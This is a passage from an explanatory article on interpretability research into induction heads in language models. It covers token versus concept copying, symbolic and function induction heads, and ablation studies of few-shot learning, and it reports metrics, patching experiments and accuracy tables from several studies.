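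The circuits also describe only how the model handles sequences it predicts well. For exact repeats, the researchers kept sequences on which the model was right at every tested position. For approximate repeats, they required an average accuracy above 80%. A model might use other components on the short, heavily changed repeats it often gets wrong.

Protein models differ from text models in ways that affect matching. They can use context on both sides of a gap, while a model that predicts the next token has only what came before. They also have a small vocabulary. A head like those in GPT-2 small can keep 20 amino acids completely separate, but not that model's whole vocabulary. This crowding may cause some of the approximate matching in text models, but it is unlikely to cause it in protein models.

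The study tested whether the model could match approximate repeats, but the masked amino acid was always identical to its counterpart in the other copy, so the model could succeed by copying the amino acid at the aligned position. Pomerants and colleagues did not test cases where the two differed. For example, if the other copy had an I where the answer was V, the model would have had to produce a related amino acid instead of the one it attended to.

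## Copying the meaning of a word instead of its tokens

The protein models could output the amino acid they attended to, but a model that translates has to read a word in one language and produce it in another. The two words often have different numbers of tokens. "Potatoes" may be split into "pot" and "atoes", while the French "pommes de terre" has four tokens. A head that copies one token at a time can't translate the word, because no single French token corresponds to "pot" and repeating a French token wouldn't produce English.

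In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Sheridan Feucht and three colleagues at Northeastern University proposed that language models copy text in two ways. Token induction heads copy the next token verbatim. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name, which later layers turn into tokens. The researchers tested this in four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

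The proposal builds on earlier findings about words that span several tokens. "Cardinals" splits into "card" and "inals", and neither piece has the meaning of the whole word. Models tend to combine the pieces at the last token, so the vector at "inals" represents the whole word. A head that reads this vector could copy the word's meaning in one step, however many tokens the word has.

### Telling the two kinds of head apart

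Feucht's (2026) slides, *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, explain the method with the text "I hear the cardinals! I hear the". The next token is "card", and both kinds of head should help to predict it. If a head at the second "the" has copied the whole word, its output should also make "inals" more likely after "card", whereas the output of a head that copied only "card" should not.

The researchers measured this by activation patching. Each prompt contained a run of random tokens followed by a name, then a line break, the same random tokens again and the first token of the name. They saved each head's output at the last random token, just before the name began again. In a second prompt, they replaced everything before the line break with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then inserted one saved output at the same position and measured how much it helped:

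concept copying score = average of [ P(c₂ with the saved output) − P(c₂ without it) ],

where c₂ is the second token of the name. The average covers 1,024 names from a collection of factual statements. For the token copying score, random tokens take the place of the name, and the researchers measured the first of them, r₁, instead of the second:

token copying score = average of [ P(r₁ with the saved output) − P(r₁ without it) ].

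Suppose the model gives "inals" a probability of 1.0% after "card" in the second prompt, and inserting a head's output raises this to 1.1%. That word then contributes 0.001 to the head's concept copying score. Even the top concept head in Llama-2-7b, head 14.1 (layer 14, head 1), averaged only 0.0011, about ten times the next-highest score. Because the effects are so small, the scores are useful mainly for ranking heads, and the evidence that the heads matter comes from experiments that change many of them together.

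A head could also raise the probability of the second token by copying two tokens at a time without treating them as a word. To check for this, the researchers also measured the effect on the second token of the random sequences. Some heads made that token more likely, but in every model the largest effect was at most a third as large as for names.

The concept copying score favours earlier layers. The head writes its output at the position before the name begins, but the model predicts the name's second token from the next position. A later layer has to move the information there, so a head in the last layer could never score. The top concept heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while the token heads were more scattered and more often late, but the way the score works may explain some of that difference.

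### Where the heads attend

If concept heads copy whole words, they should attend to the end of the word. The researchers tested this separately from the copying scores by measuring each head's attention to the last token of a name that was about to recur. For comparison, they used the usual prefix-matching score, which measures attention to the earlier copy of the next token in random sequences. They adjusted both measures for the size of what a head would copy from each position, because heads often attend to tokens from which they copy almost nothing.

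One example repeats a phrase containing "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane". When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat the word, its top token heads attend to "window" and its top concept heads to "ane". Across all heads in that model, the token copying score correlated with attention to the next token at 0.63, and the concept copying score correlated with attention to the last token at 0.44. Both correlations were significant in all four models, but the 0.44 correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between heads. The researchers suggest that attention to the end of a word is lower because it can spread over the word's length. For example, a head might already process "windowp" as most of a word.

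The two rankings shared few top heads. Across all heads, the two copying scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. So a head that copies random tokens well is usually not one that fetches whole names.

### Which tasks fail without each kind

To find out what the heads do, the researchers gave the models a list of ten words followed by a parallel list, and asked for its last item. After a French list ending in "froid" and "mort", for example, the English list would reach "cold", and the model would have to continue with "death". They scored only the first token of the answer and excluded pairs of different words that begin with the same token. They then removed increasing numbers of heads from the top of each ranking, replacing each head's output with its average on ordinary documents. Llama-2-7b showed the clearest separation:

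| Task | Example | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | froid → cold | accuracy falls | mostly unaffected |
| Synonyms | bucket → pail | accuracy falls | mostly unaffected |
| Antonyms | messy → neat | accuracy falls | mostly unaffected |
| Upper case | live → LIVE | mostly unaffected | mostly unaffected |
| English copying | stumble → stumble | mostly unaffected | mostly unaffected |
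| Nonsense copying | random tokens | mostly unaffected | fails |

Removing concept heads damaged translation, while removing token heads damaged nonsense copying and left translation working. Each set of heads therefore does something the other can't easily replace. If translation had suffered only because it was the harder task, removing token heads should have damaged it too.

The models could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either kind of head is enough. A model can repeat "stumble" token by token, or retrieve its meaning and write the word with that meaning. The same may be true of changing a word to upper case, though Llama-3-8b seemed to use a mixture of both kinds of head for that. The synonym results are less informative because Llama-2-7b was poor at finding synonyms even before the ablation.

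### Paraphrasing instead of copying

The researchers borrowed the idea of two routes from a theory in the psychology of reading. In that theory, people can read a word by sounding out its letters or by recognizing it as a whole. Some people with brain injuries lose the first route and misread words as others with related meanings. One patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

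Models without their token heads make similar mistakes. The researchers gave Llama-2-7b a literary sentence twice and let it begin a third copy. The intact model repeated the sentence word for word, but with the top 32 token heads removed, it wrote a paraphrase. The narrator still rereads his comments on a poet's lines and catches himself borrowing light from the poet's "fiery orb". However, the model changed "in many cases" to "many times", left out an aside about pleasure and swapped the last phrases.

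In the same test, Llama-3-8b received a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list. Without its token heads, it rewrote the loop as an equivalent single line. None of the other models produced an equivalent program. Pythia-6.9b drifted much further from the original sentence and made the narrator agree with his own comments. When the researchers removed only 16 heads and supplied more of the sentence, the model copied it almost faithfully.

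These are selected examples, and the researchers didn't report how often the models paraphrased. They chose 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the models from copying altogether. A damaged model may also fill gaps with whatever usually comes next, which would explain why "comments to his lines" became the more natural "comments on his lines". That wouldn't explain the rewritten loop, because the model preserved what the program does while changing most of its tokens.

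The models also failed in free writing in ways that the scored lists didn't show. When they had to write a whole vocabulary list without their token heads, Llama-3-8b reproduced the words but left out the numbers, Llama-2-7b wrote sentences using several of the words, and OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b reproduced none of them. The task was much clearer in the scored version because the prompt already contained nine correct answers.

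### Losing the exact name but keeping the person

A model can also lose the exact wording when all its heads are intact. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, repeats a name from its prompt. In a typical prompt, the user says that Orwell is their friend and asks for their friend's name. The researchers stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name but let the final position, where the model produces its answer, attend to everything.

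The model then identified the right person with different tokens almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". Some of these answers added to the name instead of replacing it, such as "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". In two of the five kinds of prompt, the model often gave a wrong name or none, because the final position now attended much less to the original name. When the researchers restored that attention, nearly all the answers again identified the right person.

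The surrounding words therefore help the model reproduce a name, but they usually don't contain a copy of it. When the researchers let the final position attend to the surrounding words but not to the name, the model almost always failed. It succeeded more often when a correct description such as "a physicist" was added after "Einstein", while "a human" or the wrong profession helped little or not at all.

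He and colleagues also restricted which layers could read the name from the final position. Access in the second half of the model was enough, while access in the first half was useless. Most of the contribution came from one group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end, and removing access in either group caused the most failures. In the first of these tests, the researchers counted any form of the right name as a success, so the result shows where the model recovers the person's identity but not necessarily where it recovers the exact tokens.

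These layers are later, relative to the model's depth, than Llama-2-7b's top concept head, which is in layer 14 of 32. The results may still be compatible, because the models differ and the concept copying score detects late heads poorly. He and colleagues didn't examine individual heads, and it remains unknown whether token and concept heads produce the effect. All 100 names belonged to famous people, and the model can replace "Orwell" with "George" only because it learned who Orwell was during training.

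### Moving a meaning between languages

If concept heads carry meaning without its language, their output should work in a prompt about different languages. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* tested this with translation prompts, each containing five worked examples and a new word to translate. In one pair of prompts, the first was for translating the Spanish "niño" ("child") into Italian, and the second was for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The paper took the outputs of the top concept heads at the end of the first prompt and inserted them at the end of the second, repeating this for each token the model generated.

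The model answered "孩子", Chinese for "child", so the inserted outputs had changed which word it translated but not the language of its answer. If the heads had carried Italian tokens, the answer should have been in Italian. The effect was strongest with about 80 of Llama-2-7b's 1,024 heads. Feucht reports that the model then produced the transferred word in Chinese almost 40% of the time, close to its normal accuracy at translating from Japanese into Chinese. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted if it contained the correct word or was part of it. The researchers saw similar results in Llama-3-8b and with two other combinations of languages.

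Function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates, had the opposite effect: they changed the output language but kept the word's meaning. When the researchers moved these outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, Llama-2-7b translated the original German word into English instead of Russian. The result depended on the languages, though, and the same intervention from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one did not produce Italian.

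Translation seems to need information about both meaning and language, since removing either set of heads damaged it. The sets aren't fully separate, because in both Llama models the head with the highest concept copying score also had by far the highest function vector score. The division between meaning and language therefore describes each set as a whole better than it describes individual heads.

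Later work supports the idea that models reuse the same heads across languages. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) examined all 56 translation directions between eight languages in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. They replaced the sentence to translate with an unrelated one and estimated how much each head's response to this change affected the probability of the original translation. The languages and the task stayed the same, so this method identifies heads that carry information about the sentence. Many of the most important heads were the same in most directions, and some ranked in the top 20 in all 56.

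These heads had much smaller effects when the "translation" was the same sentence in the same language, as expected if token heads can handle verbatim copying by themselves. When Brinton and colleagues removed ten of the heads that helped most with each target language, translation quality fell roughly twice as much as when they removed random heads from the same layers. The models also became worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions within one language, though performance on a grammar test suffered less. The researchers didn't calculate concept copying scores, so these heads may or may not be concept induction heads. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between heads that retrieve text as written and "retrieval-transition heads", which are identified using prompts with the source in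 one language and the answer in another.

### What the heads read from a word

The experiments so far show what happens when a head's output changes. The head's weights give another view of copying, because the output-value circuit determines what a head would write if it gave all its attention to one position. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added together these circuits for the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

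L = Σ W_O W_V.

Multiplying a word's vector by L shows roughly what the concept heads would copy from it. For "cardinals", this "concept lens" gives meanings related to birds, Catholicism or sport, depending on the text before the word. The researchers built a token lens in the same way from the top 80 token heads.

They tested the lenses with arithmetic on words. If the difference between a capital and its country is always about the same, then

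Athens − Greece + China ≈ Beijing.

For each word, they took the vector at its last token after a fixed opening such as "She travelled to", applied a lens, and checked whether the result was closest to the right answer among the words in that task. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time with the concept lens, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The concept lens worked best on relations of meaning, such as capitals and family members. The token lens worked better when the spelling changed, as in "coding" − "code" + "dance" ≈ "dancing".

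Both lenses could handle plural nouns, where "cows" differs from "cow" in meaning as well as spelling, but only the token lens could handle the change from "search" to "searches", which mostly reflects grammatical agreement. The lenses didn't always beat the sum of all heads, and had no advantage on comparatives such as "big" and "bigger", for example.

Each lens also lets all 4,096 dimensions of a word's vector through to some degree, whereas a strict subspace would exclude some directions completely. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest directions, accuracy stayed about the same but didn't improve. The heads therefore emphasize different information without completely separating meaning from spelling. Feucht acknowledges in the slides that this didn't fit a simpler explanation based on a semantic subspace.

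### How separate the two routes are

Some heads copy both tokens and word meanings. In Llama-2-7b, head 11.2 has the third-highest token copying score but also attends to the end of "windowpane", and head 13.23, a concept head, gives some attention to the next token. The researchers suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b have more heads that rank near the top for both kinds of copying than the Llama models do, and removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also damaged its ability to copy nonsense.

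When the researchers repeated the ablations in Llama-2-7b with French words of one, two or three tokens, removing concept heads did less damage to the translation of single-token words than of longer ones. Token heads may help to copy the meaning of single-token words, because the next token is also the end of the word. The two kinds of head could still be told apart on these words, so they don't differ only in how they handle longer words.

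The results for Pythia-6.9b are the hardest to reconcile with the idea of two separate routes. Removing its token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, while English copying stayed relatively good. The researchers had no good explanation, but they suggested that the model's two kinds of copying might not have fully separated, since it had trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models.

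The training history of OLMo-2-7b fits that suggestion. Some of its top concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training and became concept heads later. The pattern was less clear in Pythia. Concept heads probably don't need to go through a stage of strong verbatim copying first, because Şahin and colleagues found that they still develop when training discourages it.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the two routes in a different task. A text introduces a technician as "he" and a customer as "she", then returns to the technician and leaves a gap for the pronoun. A model could fill the gap by retrieving the pronoun linked to "technician" or by repeating the most recent pronoun. The researchers treat the first as concept copying and the second as token copying.

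In several models, a few heads were critical for finding the technician's pronoun. Removing 11 of them reduced accuracy from 94% to 16% in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and from 80% to 16% in the 7-billion-parameter one, while removing random heads had little effect. But in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones. Repeating the latest pronoun generally seemed to depend on many heads with small effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, though, removing one of these token heads raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which suggests that the two routes can compete.

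This is weaker evidence for concept heads than it first appears. "He" is a single token, so both routes can end in the same literal copying. Trinley and colleagues chose heads by which person's pronoun they promoted, not by whether they carried a whole word. Their results show that different heads read from different places in a text, but don't establish that one group copies meaning and the other copies tokens.

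### Whether one head can still do both jobs

The two-route results are compatible with Olsson and colleagues' example of a translation head that also copies random tokens. Some heads in Llama-2-7b also seem to do both, and a small overlap between two rankings doesn't rule out others.

The results do undermine generalizing from a few such heads to induction heads in general. The heads that matter most for translation are mostly not the ones that are best at copying random tokens, and removing the best random-token copiers leaves translation largely intact. Olsson and colleagues' random-token test would have missed many of the concept heads. Their suggestion that models copy loosely holds up better than their suggestion that the same heads usually do the exact copying.

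### Loose copying, but perhaps not loose matching

The vocabulary lists show that a model can copy a meaning, but not that it finds that meaning by matching similar text. In the published examples, both lists are numbered, so a head could produce the tenth translation by matching "10." exactly and copying the meaning of the word that followed it earlier. The concept copying score has the same limitation, because the random tokens before a name are an exact repeat. It therefore selects heads that can combine strict matching with loose copying, whereas Luger and colleagues' rhyme-matching head combines loose matching with strict copying.

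The matching can't work exactly as it does in the two-head circuit, though. In "the windowpane", the previous-token label on "ane" would be "p", but when the head is about to copy the word, the current token is a later "the", so the two don't match. To attend to "ane", the head must use other information, perhaps about what came before the whole word or about a longer stretch of text. The researchers didn't trace where this information comes from.

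Translation prompts don't settle the question either. To translate "niño" at the end of a Spanish–Italian prompt, the model needs to find the latest Spanish word, which it can do from the word's position in the repeated format. Paraphrasing is somewhat better evidence of loose matching. After changing part of a sentence, the model still continues with the remaining parts, even though its text no longer matches the original exactly. But most of the nearby words still match, so soft context matching could be enough to find where to continue.

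A more demanding test would remove the numbers from the two lists and start the translated one partway through. After "apple", the model would have to find "pomme" and produce the English for the next French word. It couldn't keep its place by counting or matching "10.". Before removing the concept heads, researchers could check whether they attend to the right word. Over long distances, finding the word may well be the harder part. In Oskin's tests, the code to copy was the same for both kinds of question, but the model rarely found it when the question was descriptive.

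## Matching by relation or by role in a pattern

Two passages can follow the same pattern without sharing any words or meanings. In "dog cat dog" and "pen cup pen", the third word repeats the first, so most readers would then continue "sun hat" with "sun". Passages can also share a relation, as when one mentions Mary and a later one calls her "the girl".

Olsson and colleagues wrote that calling their abstract heads induction heads was "not a metaphor or a blurring of the definition", because those heads had passed the random-token test. Other researchers have since used the name for heads they found without that test, so it is less clear that these later heads belong to the same circuit.

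### Heads that link related words

In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for what they called semantic induction heads, which attend to one member of a related pair and raise the logit of the other. In a sentence about a nice pen for writing, such a head might attend to "pen" and make "nice" or "writing" more likely.

They tested InternLM2-1.8B, an open model with 384 heads, on three grammatical relations (subject, object and modifier) and seven relations between things, such as "part of", "used for" and "kind of". To score a head, they kept only the positions where it gave the first member of a pair more than 2.2 times as much attention as any other token. They converted the head's output there into a probability p(t) for each token t in the text so far, then calculated

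q(t) = max(0, p(t) − average p)

relation index = q(second member) / Σ q(t).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p averages 0.02 over the earlier tokens, "writing" gets 0.05, "nice" gets 0.03 and the rest are below average. "Writing" is 0.03 above the average and "nice" is 0.01 above it, so the index for "pen" and "writing" is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75.

Averaged over many real pairs, the highest indexes were close to 0.3 for subjects and objects and a little lower for modifiers. They stayed below 0.1 when Ren and colleagues replaced the second member of each pair with the tenth token of the text. Between 5 and 15 heads stood out for each of the seven other relations. For those, the researchers had replaced the things with single capital letters, so a head could not rely on knowing that pens are for writing. But it could have favoured tokens near the letter it attended to. Related things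 are often close together, and the tenth-token baseline doesn't control for that.

Ren and colleagues plotted copying scores alongside the relation indexes but didn't calculate how much the copying heads and relation heads overlap. In a model they trained, some heads' copying scores began to rise after 200 steps, while some relation indexes began to rise only after 1,000 or 2,000. Other heads' copying scores started falling at about 1,000 steps. Copying heads may have been turning into relation heads, but the curves don't show whether the heads whose copying scores fell were the ones whose relation indexes rose.

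Even a high relation index shows association rather than pattern completion, which would require a head to use one pair to predict the second member of another. A semantic induction head needs only one related pair in the text, and unlike an ordinary induction head, it can attend to "pen" from any later position, whatever the current token is. The index also counts only positions after both words have appeared, so it measures how much a head promotes a word already in the text. This is closer to the parroting that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found than to [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B].

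### Completing a pattern with new tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that does require this. Each prompt gives two examples of a rule, ABA or ABB, and the start of a third. The examples share no tokens. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with 5,120 heads, completed 95% of 2,000 such prompts correctly. In the following one, each slash stands for a line break and the answer is "ks":

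`iac ^ ilege ^ iac / ptest ^ yi ^ ptest / ks ^ ixe ^`

A standard induction head can't produce this answer. The final "^" appears five times earlier, followed by "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe". Soft context matching would find the right places, because the separators make the third items of the first two lines the best partial matches. But those items are "iac" and "ptest", so copying either one literally would still give the wrong answer.

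Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the problem in three stages:

| Heads | Layers | Attend from | Attend to | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | early | the second "ptest" | the first "ptest" | "same as the first item" |
| Symbolic induction heads | middle | the final "^" | the third items, "iac" and "ptest" | "next comes the first item again" |
| Retrieval heads | late | the final "^" | "ks" | "ks" |

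The symbol abstraction heads match identical tokens, as the toy circuit does, but they copy the earlier token's position in its line instead of the token itself. In an ABB prompt, the third item attends to the second and receives the label "same as the second item", which Yang and colleagues call an abstract variable. The symbolic induction heads carry this label to the end of the prompt, and the retrieval heads use it to find the right token in the unfinished line.

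### Separating the rule from the token

To test this account, the researchers used activation patching with prompts that separate the rule from the answer:

| Prompt (separators omitted) | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe` | ABA | ks |
| `ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks` | ABB | ks |
| `iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ixe ks` | ABA | ixe |

The top two prompts have the same answer but different rules. If a head carries only the answer token, moving its output from the ABB prompt to the ABA prompt above it should change nothing. If it carries the rule, the model should apply ABB to "ks ixe" and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both original prompts. The causal mediation score measures this shift:

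score = [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] with the moved output − [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] without it.

The researchers identified symbol abstraction heads by moving outputs at the third item of each example, and symbolic induction heads by moving them at the final "^". For retrieval heads, they used the two ABA prompts, where only the answer differs. The highest scores for single heads were roughly 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 respectively. Each effect is modest, but the heads appeared in the expected order of layers and mostly attended to the predicted positions.

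The researchers then ablated heads of each of the three kinds, highest-scoring first. In each case, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result. This is good evidence that the model needs all three stages.

A simple classifier could also identify the rule from the heads' outputs. It was 98.6% accurate for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% accurate for symbolic induction heads when trained on one set of tokens and tested on another. The outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens, so the labels are not purely abstract.

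Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a similar change across whole layers, mainly in the open Qwen3 models. They compared sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". The vectors for the two vocabularies were most alike in the middle layers, where the tokens themselves became harder to identify. This fits the location of the symbolic induction heads but doesn't show which heads are responsible.

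### A role can be a position

In an ABA prompt, a head could find the earlier third items in two ways. It could match the variable that came before them, just as an ordinary induction head matches the previous token, or it could match their place in the line. Yang and colleagues separated these possibilities with four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB. They measured how well the similarities between the symbolic induction heads' queries and keys fitted each explanation:

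| Part of the head | Correlation with place in the example | Correlation with previous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Keys | 0.73 | 0.29 |

The heads therefore seem to find earlier items mainly by position. The abstract label matters more for what they copy, since the similarities between their values correlated at 0.69 with the variables and only 0.19 with the tokens. In this task, matching by role may mostly be counting places between separators. Examples of different lengths would be a harder test, because the same role could then have different positions.

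### One strategy, but not always the same heads

Yang and colleagues ran the identity-rule task on 13 models. With ten examples, the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were almost always right, and all of them had heads of each kind. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had almost no symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, as one would expect if symbol abstraction is necessary for the task.

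Small models can learn such patterns when they train on them directly. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) trained models on sequences built from abstract templates and found that two layers were enough. GPT-2 therefore probably fails because of its training as well as its size.

Llama-3.1 70B also showed the three stages on analogies. In one task, it saw a change such as "i j k" to "i j l" and had to make the same change with new letters. In another, it completed pairs of synonyms or antonyms. The symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, compared with 0.54 for ABA and ABB, so the heads that matter for one relation can be quite different from those that matter for another, even when the arrangement is the same. In the letter task, the MLP layers had most of their effect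 after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first copies a letter and then moves it along the alphabet.

Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the three stages in three families of models and traced how they change as the prompt gains examples. The circuit was already working before the models were accurate, and the contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Moving activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% with no examples and from 17% to 88% with one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, another version of the same work, adds that moving activations from the induction stage also worked between prompts with no tokens in common, which would not have been possible if the heads copied tokens.

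### Copying an operation

In Yang and colleagues' main task, the answer is still somewhere in the prompt. In the accuracy tests in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), it never appeared among the examples. Ye, Jia and Ren gave models false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", then asked for 3+3. A model that has picked up the pattern should answer 7. All six models could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples.

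Ye and colleagues traced the mechanism in Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google. Previous-token heads attend from each false answer to the "=" before it, where the model has already started to compute the true sum. The researchers think these heads record the difference between the false answer and the true sum. Later heads, which they call function induction heads, attend from the last "=" to the earlier answers and write the instruction to add one. A few heads in the final two layers help combine the results.

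Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on a prompt of true sums. Accuracy on the false sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed little. Each function induction head writes only part of the operation. For an input x, one promotes x + 1, another suppresses x − 1 and a third promotes all digits greater than x.

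The same six heads contributed to other tasks that shift an answer, including a cipher that replaces each letter with one further along the alphabet. In Llama-2, these heads do not overlap with function vector heads, but in Llama-3.1 70B, Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction scores correlated with function vector scores at 0.86. The term "abstract induction head" therefore probably covers more than one kind of head too.

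### Following a relation to the right word

Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025) extended the term in another direction in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, which dates from December 2024. Their benchmark uses prompts such as "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", where the answer is "animal". Harder versions also replace the repeated name with a related word, such as "the girl".

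One definition of an induction head is broad enough to cover the harder kinds of matching. In "Mary has a dog … The girl", the head attends from "girl" to "dog". This differs from the toy circuit in two ways, because "girl" matches "Mary" only by a relation, and "dog" is linked to "Mary" by grammar without being the next token.

The definition is broader than the evidence for it. Ni and colleagues traced circuits for eight tasks in the open model Vicuna-33B, and all eight use the same name in both places. The induction heads carry information about "dog" to the second "Mary", and later heads use it to find "dog" again and produce "animal". The circuits show heads that follow a grammatical link from a repeated name, but not heads that connect "girl" to "Mary".

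Some evidence from the harder tasks is indirect. Several groups of heads attended less to the expected words when neither step could rely on an identical match. Forcing the heads to attend to those words raised accuracy substantially, so the model's errors came at least partly from failing to find them.

### What would count as the same circuit

The claim that these are all induction heads could mean at least three things. The heads that complete abstract patterns could be the same ones that copy random tokens. They could combine an earlier labelling step with a later match in the same way as the two-head circuit. Or they could have the same kind of output, raising the logit of the token they attend to. The studies give different answers:

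| Heads | Same heads as the random-token copiers | Match using an earlier label | Copy the attended token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic induction (Ren and colleagues) | not established | no | no, a related word |
| Symbolic induction (Yang and colleagues) | mostly not | mainly by position | no, a label |
| Retrieval (Yang and colleagues) | not established | yes | yes |
| Function induction (Ye and colleagues) | not established | not established | no, part of "+1" |
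| Relation-following induction (Ni and colleagues) | not established | not established | no, information for later heads |

Only Yang and colleagues measured the overlap. Across all the heads in Llama-3.1 70B, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of just 0.11 with the prefix-matching score. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the two sets of heads are disjoint, because most heads probably do neither task, and the correlation could be low even if a few do both. Ablating each set and testing both tasks would be more informative, as it was for token and concept induction heads. If removing the random-token copiers left the ABA task intact, and removing the symbolic induction heads left random copying intact, the two mechanisms would be functionally separate.

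Although these circuits share the name "induction head", their induction heads use the output of earlier heads differently. In the two-head circuit, the label from the previous-token head goes into the induction head's key, so it determines where the head attends. Yang and colleagues describe the label from the symbol abstraction heads as going into the symbolic induction head's value instead, where it determines what the head copies. Ye and colleagues also found their previous-token heads by tracing what feeds the values of the function induction heads.

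Function induction heads might still use the standard circuit to find the earlier answers. Each answer comes right after an "=", and the heads attend to it from another "=", as exact prefix matching would produce. Ye and colleagues' patching couldn't have detected this, because the prompts with true and false sums differ only in their answers, so the label "preceded by =" is the same in both. Running the six heads on repeated random tokens would be a simple test. If they scored highly, they would combine strict matching with an output that isn't a copy of any token.

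Retrieval heads come closest to the original induction heads on the other two criteria, though they aren't named after induction. Their queries mostly represent a variable from earlier layers, their keys partly represent variables, and their values mostly represent tokens. They use labels to find "ks" and then copy it exactly. But they attend to the token with the matching label, while an induction head attends to the token after the match.

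Defining induction by composition alone would make the category too broad, because many transformer circuits have one head write information that a later head uses. One example is the GPT-2 circuit that works out who receives something, which few people would call induction. Also requiring literal copying would exclude symbolic and function induction heads, as well as concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning. In these studies, "induction" is better understood as the problem of predicting the next item from earlier examples, which models solve with several different arrangements of heads.

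## Whether few-shot learning depends on copying heads

Some of the heads that complete abstract patterns don't copy tokens at all, so it is unclear how much few-shot accuracy depends on the heads that do. Researchers have tested this by finding induction heads with the random-token test, removing them, and checking whether the model can still learn from examples. Two such studies reached nearly opposite conclusions. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that removing a few induction heads could bring accuracy close to chance. Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models hardly need these heads for few-shot tasks, as long as they keep another kind of head that carries information about the task.

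### Removing the heads that match random tokens

Crosbie and Shutova studied the open models Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and did not require a high copying score. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads with average outputs from ordinary text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

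Their main tasks use invented labels, so a model can't know the answers from training. In the repetition task, the model should label four letters "Foo" if they repeat two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they are random. In one of the word tasks, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". A harder version has four combinations and four labels. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell as follows:

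| Task and number of examples | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, 10 | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs, two labels, 5 | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.1% | 51.6% | 78.8% |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

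Removing only about ten heads caused the drop of about 32 percentage points in the first row. InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern, though removing 1% of its heads had a smaller effect.

The repetition task may exaggerate how much the heads contribute to learning from examples. In "X H X H", an induction head attends from the second "X" to the first "H", so it responds to the pattern the model has to label. Without such heads, the model may not detect the repeat, even if it has learned what "Foo" means. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing more than three of the top induction heads left Llama-3.1-8B unable to detect the patterns in tasks like these. The researchers suggest that the heads detect the pattern and later components act on it.

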